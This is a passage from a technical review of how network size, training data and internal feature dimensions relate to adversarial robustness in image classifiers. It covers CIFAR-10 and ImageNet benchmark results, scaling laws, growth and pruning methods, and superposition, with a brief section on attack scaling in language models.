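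This is a worst case, and real image classes are not arbitrary labels on a cube. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that classes in real image datasets are too far apart for the usual perturbations to turn an image from one class into an image from another. They concluded that accurate, robust classifiers exist for these datasets and can change slowly around the data. One such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If any two images from different classes are more than 2*r* apart, a change of length *r* cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) also conclude that greater separation favours robust models, but note that researchers have no standard way to measure it.

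Separation between classes means that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, but it does not limit how large a network must be to achieve both. The nearest-image classifier needs every possible image of each class, and Egosi and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues gave no specific bound on the network's size. In the cube example, the classes are ten times as far apart as the attack can move a coordinate, yet the robust classifier can still need exponential size. To rule that out for photographs, we would need to know that their classes have a simple enough structure, and the distance between classes does not establish this. The distances between collected images can also overestimate the separation, since an image outside the dataset may lie closer to another class.

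Poor robustness on new images may also come from a shortage of training data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 result on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, in which robust learning under ℓ∞ attacks required on the order of √*d* times as many examples as standard learning, where *d* is the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10, √*d* is about 55. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity improves robust accuracy on new data much less than it improves the training loss. A network could therefore be large enough to represent a robust classifier but have too few training examples to learn it.

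Neither the exponential bound nor the separation result requires high-dimensional features. A network that solves the cube problem could compute the label of the nearest corner and pass only that number to its final layer. It would need an enormous number of parameters, but its penultimate-layer features would have one dimension.

### A theorem on in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, linked capacity to the robustness of in-context learning, which is a different kind of robustness. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer of linear self-attention. Each prompt contains *N* examples of a linear regression task, defined by a weight vector with *d* entries, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input.

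The adversary changes the distribution of tasks instead of perturbing an input. Its budget *s* limits how far it can shift that distribution in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If *m* is the dimension of each attention head, the worst-case error is at most

$$\text{error without a shift}+C_1 s\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\frac{s^2}{\sqrt N}+O\Big(\frac1N\Big)$$

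For a fixed amount of allowed extra error, the shift that the model is guaranteed to tolerate grows at least as fast as √*m*. Quadrupling the head dimension therefore doubles the guaranteed shift. In synthetic experiments with *m* from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as about *m*<sup>0.45</sup>, close to the predicted square root. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the theory only qualitatively, and only for models capable of in-context learning.

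This theorem guarantees that larger models tolerate larger shifts, but it does not prove that smaller ones must fail, because the error bound is an upper limit and a small model's actual error may be far below it. The theorem also does not cover image classifiers or attacks on pixels. Capacity here does mean representation dimension, since *m* is the number of dimensions available in each attention head. But the designer chooses *m* before training, and the theorem does not determine how many of those dimensions the trained model's features occupy.

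## Network size and robust accuracy in later experiments

Larger networks are usually more robust when the training data and method stay the same, but size accounts for only a small part of the progress since 2017. On CIFAR-10, better training methods and more training images have each raised robust accuracy by over ten percentage points, while making a network seven times larger typically adds two to four points. Some networks have achieved higher robust accuracy than record-holding networks two to three times their size.

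### The most robust networks

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is a WideResNet-34-10 (depth 34, width multiplier 10) with 46 million parameters. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 44.04%. The best result rose from there to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The top network on RobustBench is now a WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71%. It should have about 365 million parameters, since the versions with 70 and 82 layers have 267 and 316 million.

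The CIFAR-10 ranking has not changed much since. All 98 robust models that Bunzel took from it in 2026 dated from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is the same WideResNet-94-16 with an extra operation inserted after training, and attacks that approximate the gradient of this operation lower the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The operation therefore did not make the original network more robust.

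*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not in the ranking, 74.97% under AutoAttack. The result comes from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The largest model in the paper, ViT-L/2, has about as many parameters as a WideResNet-70-16.

On ImageNet, where perturbations are usually limited to 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in the *RobustBench* tables is 59.68%, for a transformer called Swin-L. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) say the largest earlier models had about 200 million parameters. They trained a transformer with one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The larger model, the extra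 data and a new training schedule all contributed, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

The leading CIFAR-10 models also train on far more images than the 50,000 in the dataset. The WideResNet-94-16 used 300 million synthetic images, and the previous record holders used 50 million. Diffusion models generated most of these images. To measure the effect of network size, we need to compare networks trained on the same images.

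### Separating size from data and training

RobustBench lists several training methods at more than one network size. The table shows four that used the same added images to train both a WideResNet-28-10 (about 36 million parameters) and a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million).

| Year of method | Added training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Extra images, not synthetic | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 points |
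| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 points |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 points |
| 2022 | 1 million synthetic | 61.04% | 63.35% | 2.3 points |

A PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, reached 58.50% robust accuracy when trained by the method with 100 million synthetic images. At this end of the size range, roughly tripling the number of parameters added almost five points.

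Larger networks improve robust accuracy less when training uses no added images. The LAS-AT method reached 56.26% with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with a WideResNet-70-16, which has almost six times as many parameters. Doubling the width of a WideResNet-34-10, which roughly quadruples its parameters, improved two other methods by 0.8 points each.

Changing the data makes a larger difference than this. The 2020 method in the table reached 57.14% with a WideResNet-70-16 trained without added images, 8.7 points less than with them. A 2023 method trained the same architecture on 50 million images from a better diffusion model and reached 70.69%. With 100 million synthetic images, even the PreActResNet-18 beat a WideResNet-70-16 that had about 24 times as many parameters but was trained only on CIFAR-10.

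Better training methods alone have also raised robust accuracy a great deal. The WideResNet-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues reached 44.04%, and a 2022 method reached 58.04% with the same architecture and no added images. The small PreActResNet-18 now has robust accuracy 14 points higher than the original network, which was four times its size.

These comparisons are between methods that differ in many details, but Wu and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They trained the smaller of their two transformers, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real and generated images, for 1,000 epochs on each mixture. Under a 40-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated.

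They also compared a larger network with longer training:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A training step for ViT-L/2 took about 3.3 times as long as one for ViT-B/2, so the runs in the two middle rows used similar amounts of compute. Training the smaller network for longer gave slightly higher robust accuracy than using the larger one. Training the larger network for longer gave the best result, with about 16 times the compute of the run in the first row.

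Size has a clearer effect on ImageNet. One 2023 method reached robust accuracies of 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70% with four increasingly large versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. But the largest network from a 2022 method that used a different architecture reached 47.60%, less than the smallest ConvNeXt. Similarly, Khachaturov and Mullins found little correlation between size and robustness across model families.

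Sun and colleagues used standard training on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then added generated images. As the amount of data grew, the share of correctly classified images that the networks still classified correctly after an attack first fell and later rose. The turning point came last for CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets. A study that changes network size and the amount of data together could therefore attribute an effect of the data to network size.

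### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For a given quality of images, their main formula is

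$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images and *L* the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term is the extra loss from limited network size, and the second is the extra loss from limited data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. *B* and *E* depend on image quality, and better images reduce *E*.

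Training takes about 7,822*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computing forces a choice between a larger network and more images. Minimising the formula gives the best division:

$$N^*\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D^*\propto C^{0.52}$$

where *C* is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing should therefore go into a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

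By this rule, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8. With the same training compute as the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16, it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They then set their 73.71% record with a larger network and more compute.

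The formula also predicts how far extra data can make up for a smaller network. Halving the network's size from the best value raises the necessary compute by only about 10%. Since compute is proportional to *ND*, the smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images. But the first term does not depend on *D*, so as the number of images grows, the loss approaches *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *E*, and a network that is too small never reaches the target.

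That limit applies to what these networks learn with this training method, and they may be able to represent better classifiers than the ones they learn. The formula also has a narrower scope than the leaderboard comparisons, because in nearly all the runs used to fit it, the network saw each image only once. When a network trains repeatedly on the 50,000 real images, robust overfitting can prevent it from benefiting from extra parameters.

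#### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. If their scaling exponents held over this range, a billionfold increase in computing would mean about 20,000 times as many parameters and 50,000 times as many images. Debenedetti and colleagues also fitted scaling laws and found that extra computing helps adversarial training less than standard training.

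Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy may come from invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the misclassified images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of another class. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

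The human study was small, and its participants knew the research, so the close match with the scaling law could be partly luck. But in about 7% of cases, an attack within the budget apparently changed what people saw in the image. This complicates the argument that image classes are too far apart for the usual perturbations to turn one into another, even though collected images of different classes may be far apart. A larger network cannot fix errors on images that no longer show their labelled class.

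The best CIFAR-10 result since then, the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues, is only 1.3 points higher and still 15 points below the predicted ceiling. They trained a transformer for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch counts 50,000 images, as it does in the work they followed, that would be 500 million images, the same number used for the WideResNet-94-16. If so, the transformer reached slightly higher accuracy with the same amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their law only to WideResNets, so another architecture could have different constants or a different ceiling.

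### Why a wider network can be less stable

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by stability, the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A wider network can have higher clean accuracy but lower stability. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, stability under PGD was 55.0% for the simple network and 52.5% for the wide one. The wide network still had higher robust accuracy because it classified more clean images correctly.

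Training with the TRADES loss can favour a lower clean loss over more stable predictions. Suppose the penalty weight β is 6 and a narrow network has a clean loss of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.05, for a total of 0.80. A wider network might reduce the clean loss to 0.30 while the penalty rises to 0.07, for a total of 0.72. Minimising the total loss therefore favours the wider network's solution, although its predictions are 40% less stable as measured by the penalty.

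Raising β to 12 would make the total lower for the first solution (1.10) than for the second (1.14). A wide network can also represent the first solution, so training would then favour it. A penalty weight chosen for a narrow network may therefore be too low for a wide one, and comparing both at the same weight can underestimate the benefit of width.

Small changes can also add up across a wide layer. If an attack shifts every unit slightly, the largest possible change in a score is the sum of each shift times the size of its weight. The size of the initial weights is usually proportional to one over the square root of the width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of shifts but divides the weights by √2, so the largest possible change grows by a factor of √2. This is only an upper limit, because an attacker cannot control every unit separately and training can reduce the effect.

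Adversarial training without a separate loss term for clean images can have a similar result on new images, because a wider network can fit the regions around the training images more tightly without becoming smoother elsewhere.

Later results suggest that enough data can prevent the loss of stability. For the method with 100 million synthetic images, stability was 67.0% for the PreActResNet-18, 72.4% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 74.5% for the WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so nearly all the gain in robust accuracy came from stability. Even without added images, the stability of LAS-AT rose slightly, from 66.2% to 67.3%, as the network grew. Greater width therefore need not make predictions less stable, but it can do so even when the training loss falls.

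### Depth, width and the last stage

Two networks with the same number of parameters can also distribute them differently across their layers. A WideResNet has three stages, each with twice as many channels as the one before. In a WideResNet-34-10, the last stage has 640 channels and about 35 million of the network's 46 million parameters. Widening the network therefore adds most of the new parameters to this stage.

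Ye and colleagues summarise a 2021 study, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, which varied the depth and width of adversarially trained networks. In their summary, more parameters did not always improve robustness, and reducing the capacity of the last stage could even help.

Halving the last stage's channels in a WideResNet-34-10 would reduce the network from 46 million parameters to about 20 million, and the penultimate-layer features from 640 to 320. A smaller last stage could help by making the network less able to memorise its perturbed training images. If so, the advantage should shrink as the number of training images grows.

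RobustBench lists WideResNet-34-R, a reshaped network from the study, at 61.56% robust accuracy with extra training data. Averaging its weights over the course of training raised this to 62.54%. That gain, which added no parameters, was about a third of the gain from replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with a WideResNet-70-16.

A later design gives some support to the idea that data and shape interact. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) compares a redesigned network of 147 million parameters with the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16. Without additional data, the smaller network reached 61.10% robust accuracy, one point above the previous best. With extra data, it lost that lead, and RobustBench lists it at 65.79%, slightly below the 65.87% and 66.56% that two other methods reached with a WideResNet-70-16.

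Depth also has diminishing returns. One of the 2021 methods used the same million synthetic images to train a 70-layer and a 106-layer network of equal width. The deeper network should have about 410 million parameters, roughly 50% more than the other, but its robust accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. The WideResNet-82-8 of Bartoldson and colleagues is deeper than the WideResNet-70-16 but half as wide, and it was more robust with less than a third of the parameters. Part of its advantage came from more training images, so this comparison does not show that depth is better than width.

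### Pruned, distilled and directly trained small networks

Pruning can show that a small robust network exists even if ordinary training doesn't produce one. To show that a large network is necessary during training, researchers also have to train the small network directly, with equally good data and methods. Poor results from one direct attempt don't settle whether a small robust network exists or whether training has to start with a large one.

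Pruned networks have reached useful robustness on CIFAR-10, but less than the best full networks. RobustBench lists a compressed WideResNet-28-10 from *HYDRA* (2020) with 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. In other studies from 2019 and 2020, full networks of the same architecture with extra data reached between 54.92% and 62.76% robust accuracy. The *HYDRA* entry doesn't give the number of remaining weights, so we can't infer a minimum network size from its score.

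A pruned ResNet-18 from 2021 reached 40.41% robust accuracy. Full ResNet-18 networks trained by two 2022 methods without added images reached 51.06% and 52.48%, and a PreActResNet-18 trained with synthetic images reached 58.50%. Much of this gap may come from the training methods, because the pruned network was not trained with the later ones.

The pruning experiments of Ye, Xu and colleagues allow a more controlled comparison. Pruning worked for the smallest MNIST networks, which usually failed when trained directly. For the narrowest ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruning gave only 3.5 points more than direct training, so a large starting network helped but was not essential.

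For networks with tens of millions of parameters, researchers can often do without the large network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 directly, and Wu and colleagues did the same with a ViT-B/2. Both networks outperformed a WideResNet-70-16 with about three times as many parameters. Older small networks of this size were apparently limited more by their data and training than by their number of parameters.

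The optimiser can matter more than the number of parameters. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 to a clean accuracy of 75.06% with SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, and 94.35% with Lion, a newer one. For a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was almost the same with both, at 67.31% and 67.42%. Someone who used only SGD could have concluded that the transformer was unsuitable for the task. Similarly, Ye and colleagues report that the same final ResNet-18 had 51.70% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack when it had its full size from the start, and 56.52% when it grew during training.

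Distillation also uses one network to train another. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, which contain more information than the correct label alone. RobustBench lists a method called Low Temperature Distillation at 56.94% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.71% for a WideResNet-34-20, which are competitive scores for training without added images. These results show that distillation is compatible with robustness, but because both networks are large, they don't show how small a distilled student can be.

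Compressed networks do better against ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur. The top entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for corruptions come from a 2021 study of compression. The study's best single network reached 90.94% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for a standard WideResNet-28-10. However, corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network, so a network that withstands them can still fail under PGD.

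### Robustness to other kinds of attack

The same distinction matters for large studies of pretrained models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeed less often on larger image models, following the fitted line

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 points. But these attacks consisted of random perturbations, geometric masks, image corruptions and similar changes, and did not search for the worst change to each pixel. The trend is therefore compatible with standard networks of every size having almost no robust accuracy under PGD. The larger models may also have had more or better training data, which a line based only on size cannot separate.

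Attacks on language models also differ from pixel attacks because text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot shift each one slightly in the direction of a gradient. The attacker has to replace or add tokens, and often searches through many combinations. Text also has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because a single changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a long string of added nonsense may leave it intact. Researchers therefore often limit the attacker's computing power and measure how the success rate rises as that limit increases.

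*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several model families on classification tasks under more than one kind of attack. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each adversarial example but gained less robustness for the same amount of computing. For instance, a model that uses ten times as much computing per example and needs a third as many examples still uses over three times as much computing in total.

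This resembles the results on CIFAR-10. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, a larger network also needs fewer images to reach the same loss, but beyond the best size, the extra compute per image outweighs the compute saved by using fewer images. In both settings, increasing network size can improve robustness even when it isn't the most compute-efficient way to do so.

Attack success against language models rose smoothly with the attacker's computing, even when the models had been adversarially trained. The published version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, from 2025, reports that attacks improved faster with computing than adversarial training did for every model studied, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their computing. The trend was more favourable to the defender for larger models, and if this continued, it might eventually reverse the attacker's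 advantage.

Later work has not settled how size affects the robustness of language models. The 2026 theorem in *Bigger Is Safer* concerns shifts in a model's tasks, not attacks on the text of a prompt. A model could adapt well to an unfamiliar regression task and still misclassify a message after an attacker adds a few words.

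## Does using more feature dimensions mean needing more capacity?

The argument from 143 feature dimensions to a need for large networks has four premises:

1. Adversarial training raises κ.
2. κ measures how much of its capacity a network uses.
3. A network needs the capacity that it uses.
4. Mądry and colleagues observed this need when their small networks failed.

Ramesh and colleagues go from a rise in κ to a need for more capacity in two sentences. κ rises in some training settings, but it doesn't measure how much capacity a network uses, and removing nearly all of a robust network's extra penultimate-layer dimensions can leave every prediction unchanged. Those dimensions may still be necessary during training. Testing this would require limiting them during adversarial training.

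### Whether adversarial training raises κ

With adversarial training, published component counts rose twelvefold in one comparison, barely changed in another, and fell by half or more in meta-learned networks. The best argument for the premise is that people usually train robust networks with TRADES or stop training early, and both can leave more variation within each class. κ may therefore be higher in many of the robust networks in use, even if adversarial training does not always raise it.

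A fair comparison also has to keep the weight decay the same. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained vision transformers on clean CIFAR-10 images and varied only the weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered κ at 95% from 29 to 12, and raising it to 2.0 lowered κ to 6. Ramesh and colleagues used more weight decay for their standard network than for their TRADES network, and this difference would widen the gap they found. The size of the effect may be quite different in a ResNet-18.

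### Whether κ measures capacity in use

A network's features can vary in all 512 dimensions even if the network computes almost nothing. Suppose we multiply each CIFAR-10 image by a random matrix with 512 rows and 3,072 columns. The rows are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the outputs vary in 512 directions. Their κ would be well below 512, because most of the variance in images lies in a few directions. But if we instead reduce the images to their top 512 principal components, rescale these to equal variance and apply a random rotation, κ at 95% is 487, more than three times the count for the TRADES network. With a final layer on top, the network is still only a linear classifier, and the weights that produce its features don't depend on the labels.

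A very complex function can also have a one-dimensional output. For example, the 1.84-billion-parameter network that Yu and colleagues built can pass just the class number to its final layer, which gives a κ of 1.

A defender could reply that nobody trains networks like these, and that κ may still track capacity in use among networks with the same architecture and ordinary training. This is possible, but the evidence from trained networks is mixed. The Hessian-based count of parameters in use fell as robustness rose. The weight decay experiment is more favourable to the defender, since weight decay restrains the weights and probably lowers both κ and capacity in use. But that would not show whether the two also change together under adversarial training.

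### Adding channels where the features fill more dimensions

GRAPE, Ye and colleagues' growth method, applies the idea. If a high feature dimension is a sign that part of a network lacks capacity, adding channels there should improve robustness more than adding them elsewhere.

The method starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight residual blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width. At regular intervals during adversarial training, it computes a score for each block:

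$$u_l=\frac{\text{effective rank of the block's output on attacked images}}{\text{number of internal channels in the block}}$$

The block with the highest score gets about 15% more internal channels. For example, a block with an effective rank of 40 and 20 internal channels scores 2, so it would grow before a block with a rank of 60 and 60 channels, which scores 1. The new channels' outgoing weights start at zero, so the network computes the same function right after the expansion. Ten expansions bring a block to its standard width.

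Ye and colleagues compared this with growing the blocks in a fixed order, from first to last, until the network had the standard ResNet-18 shape. Some runs also used a stabilisation term, which trains the network to tolerate small shifts in its weights and puts more emphasis on vulnerable images.

| Growth | Stabilisation | Parameters, relative to a ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
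| None | No | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided by the score | No | 74.8% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Fixed order | Yes | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided by the score | Yes | 78.6% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

The full method gained 5.24 points over the fixed network. Stabilisation alone accounts for 4.35 of them, growing in a fixed order adds 0.47, and using the score to guide growth adds 0.42. The difference between 51.70% and 56.52% is therefore mostly due to stabilisation and is weak evidence about the effect of growth.

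A difference of 0.42 points is 42 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ye and colleagues give no error bars, so the score's contribution could be due to chance. They also leave testing with AutoAttack to future work. Without stabilisation, guided growth gained 1.58 points, but there was no unguided run to compare it with.

The saving of about 21% in parameters is a clearer result, though the guided network needed almost the same amount of computation as a full ResNet-18. Later blocks have many more parameters than early ones for similar computation, so the guided network must have put relatively more of its width in earlier blocks. That shape may be efficient whether or not effective rank is a good guide to it. Training the final shape from the start with stabilisation, or growing the blocks in random order, could help separate the effect of the shape from the effect of using effective rank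 to choose it.

### Whether a network needs the dimensions it uses

Suppose that 143 components do reflect capacity in use. The finished network could still do without most of them, because at most nine directions of the features *h* affect the class probabilities. Let *U* be a matrix with nine perpendicular columns of length one that cover those directions. Subtracting the average weight vector *w̄* from each class's weight vector *w*<sub>c</sub> leaves the probabilities unchanged, and apart from the biases the scores are then

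$$(w_c-\bar w)\cdot h=\big(U^{\top}(w_c-\bar w)\big)\cdot\big(U^{\top}h\big)$$

We can therefore replace the 512 features with the nine numbers *U*<sup>⊤</sup>*h* and adjust the final layer to match. This lowers κ from 143 to at most 9 and the number of parameters in this part of the network from 5,130 to 4,708. The new network computes the same function, so it gives every image the same probabilities as before and is just as robust.

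The best reply is that a wide feature space might make it easier for gradient descent to find robust weights, or that earlier layers might need many dimensions to compute the nine numbers. A κ of 143 doesn't establish either possibility, because it describes only the penultimate layer at the end of training. The AFD network had 12 components and about the same robust accuracy as an adversarially trained one, which suggests that training does not always need many components.

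Using fewer than nine dimensions leaves less distance between an image's features and the nearest decision boundary. If all ten class weight vectors have length one and an image's features equal its class's vector, this distance is 0.75 when the vectors form a regular simplex in nine dimensions. It falls to 0.31 when they are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions.

Clean accuracy can remain high even with very few feature dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the classifier of a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.5% with two dimensions in that layer and 97.2% with ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 83.1% with 20 and 83.2% with 100.

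### Narrower networks and larger perturbation budgets

The most direct support for a link between internal representations and the need for capacity comes from Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They compared the layers of a network by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. If *X* and *Y* are the centred feature matrices of two layers for the same images, then

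$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

Cianfarani and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNet-28 networks on CIFAR-10 with width multipliers of 1, 4 and 8 and perturbation budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, then compared every pair of layers on clean images. In a standard network, the layers formed blocks, with layers similar to others in their block but not to those outside it. In robust networks, these blocks were less distinct, and layers far apart were similar. Larger budgets and narrower networks strengthened this effect. They conclude that a larger budget makes the task more complex, which leaves a network of the same size with less capacity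 relative to the task.

The budget had a much stronger effect than the width. Cianfarani and colleagues note that even a tenfold increase in width did not substantially change the pattern in robust networks, and at large budgets width made little difference. If a shortage of capacity had caused the pattern, we would expect a much wider network to reverse more of it.

Similarity between distant layers is also hard to read as heavier use of capacity. If the representation changes little over many layers, those layers may contribute little. Cianfarani and colleagues call this redundancy. They also find that the deeper layers of robust networks overfit, and suggest reducing those layers' capacity.

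CKA is also barely affected by the small components that can determine κ, because it gives the most weight to directions with high variance. The made-up networks A and B have κ at 95% of 9 and 261, but if their features agree along the nine class directions and their tails are unrelated, the CKA between them is 0.9999. Something similar may happen in real networks. Cianfarani and colleagues found very similar representations after adversarial training and TRADES, whereas Su and colleagues found neural collapse after adversarial training but not after TRADES. Differences in training length may also have contributed.

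The accuracies of these networks are more informative about size. The table shows three of the ten widths, all with a budget of 8/255 for adversarial training.

| Width multiplier | Standard training, clean training images | Adversarial training, attacked training images | Adversarial training, attacked held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.68% | 50.90% | 42.92% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 89.64% | 44.13% |
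| 10 | 100.00% | 98.90% | 48.89% |

The narrowest network could fit nearly all its clean training images but only half of the attacked ones. Fitting attacked images therefore took a larger network, at least with this training method. On held-out images, a network with roughly a hundred times as many parameters scored only six points higher.

The narrowest network has only 64 penultimate-layer features, so its κ cannot exceed 64. It still reached 88% of the widest network's robust accuracy on held-out images. We cannot attribute the 12% shortfall to the number of feature dimensions, because every other layer was narrower too.

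### What the 2017 experiments measured

Mądry and colleagues varied network width and did not measure feature dimensions. Widening a network also widens its penultimate layer, so their experiments did vary the number of available dimensions, and this is the best defence of the fourth premise. But the experiments varied everything else at the same time, and the smallest MNIST networks that pruning later made robust had only 64 units in that layer. κ is therefore not needed to explain the 2017 results.

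### Superposition as a possible mechanism

Superposition could still connect robustness, dimensions and capacity. A layer is in superposition when it represents more patterns than it has dimensions. A pattern might be a wheel or a patch of fur, and each has its own direction *v*<sub>i</sub>. If pattern *i* is present with strength *a*<sub>i</sub>, the layer's output is the sum of all *a*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>. With directions of length one, reading off pattern *j* gives

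$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other patterns. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, which is impossible with more patterns than dimensions.

On ordinary images, few patterns are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine many small changes. Suppose 100 patterns share 20 dimensions and any two directions overlap by about 0.2, close to the lowest typical overlap possible. If an attacker changes each of the other 99 patterns by 0.05, always with the sign that raises the reading of pattern *j*, that reading shifts by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1. Random signs would typically shift it by 0.1.

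If robustness requires less interference, a robust network has to represent fewer patterns or give them more dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition increases a model's capacity, so reducing it to gain robustness lowers that capacity. A robust network would then need to be larger to represent the same patterns. This would support a version of the original argument based on the number of patterns per dimension.

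#### Evidence from toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the first evidence. In small networks that compress and then reconstruct their inputs, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of patterns per dimension. The paper draws no conclusion about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

The correlation might not come from interference, because a network with more patterns could also be more vulnerable by giving an attacker more patterns to exploit. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested whether training for robustness reduces superposition. Their networks compressed 100 input values into 20 dimensions. Making the inputs sparser, with fewer nonzero values at once, increased both superposition and vulnerability. At the same level of sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of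 patterns per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between patterns was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the patterns matters as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of superposition from those of width. Their toy networks received one group of numbers per class and had to choose the class whose numbers had the largest sum. The table gives robust accuracy for two widths.

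| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

At a fixed width, robustness fell as more classes shared each dimension. At a fixed ratio of classes to dimensions, the wider network was more robust, except when each class had its own dimension. Both comparisons also change the number of classes, and choosing among 20 is harder than choosing among five, so they don't fully separate the effect of width from that of the ratio.

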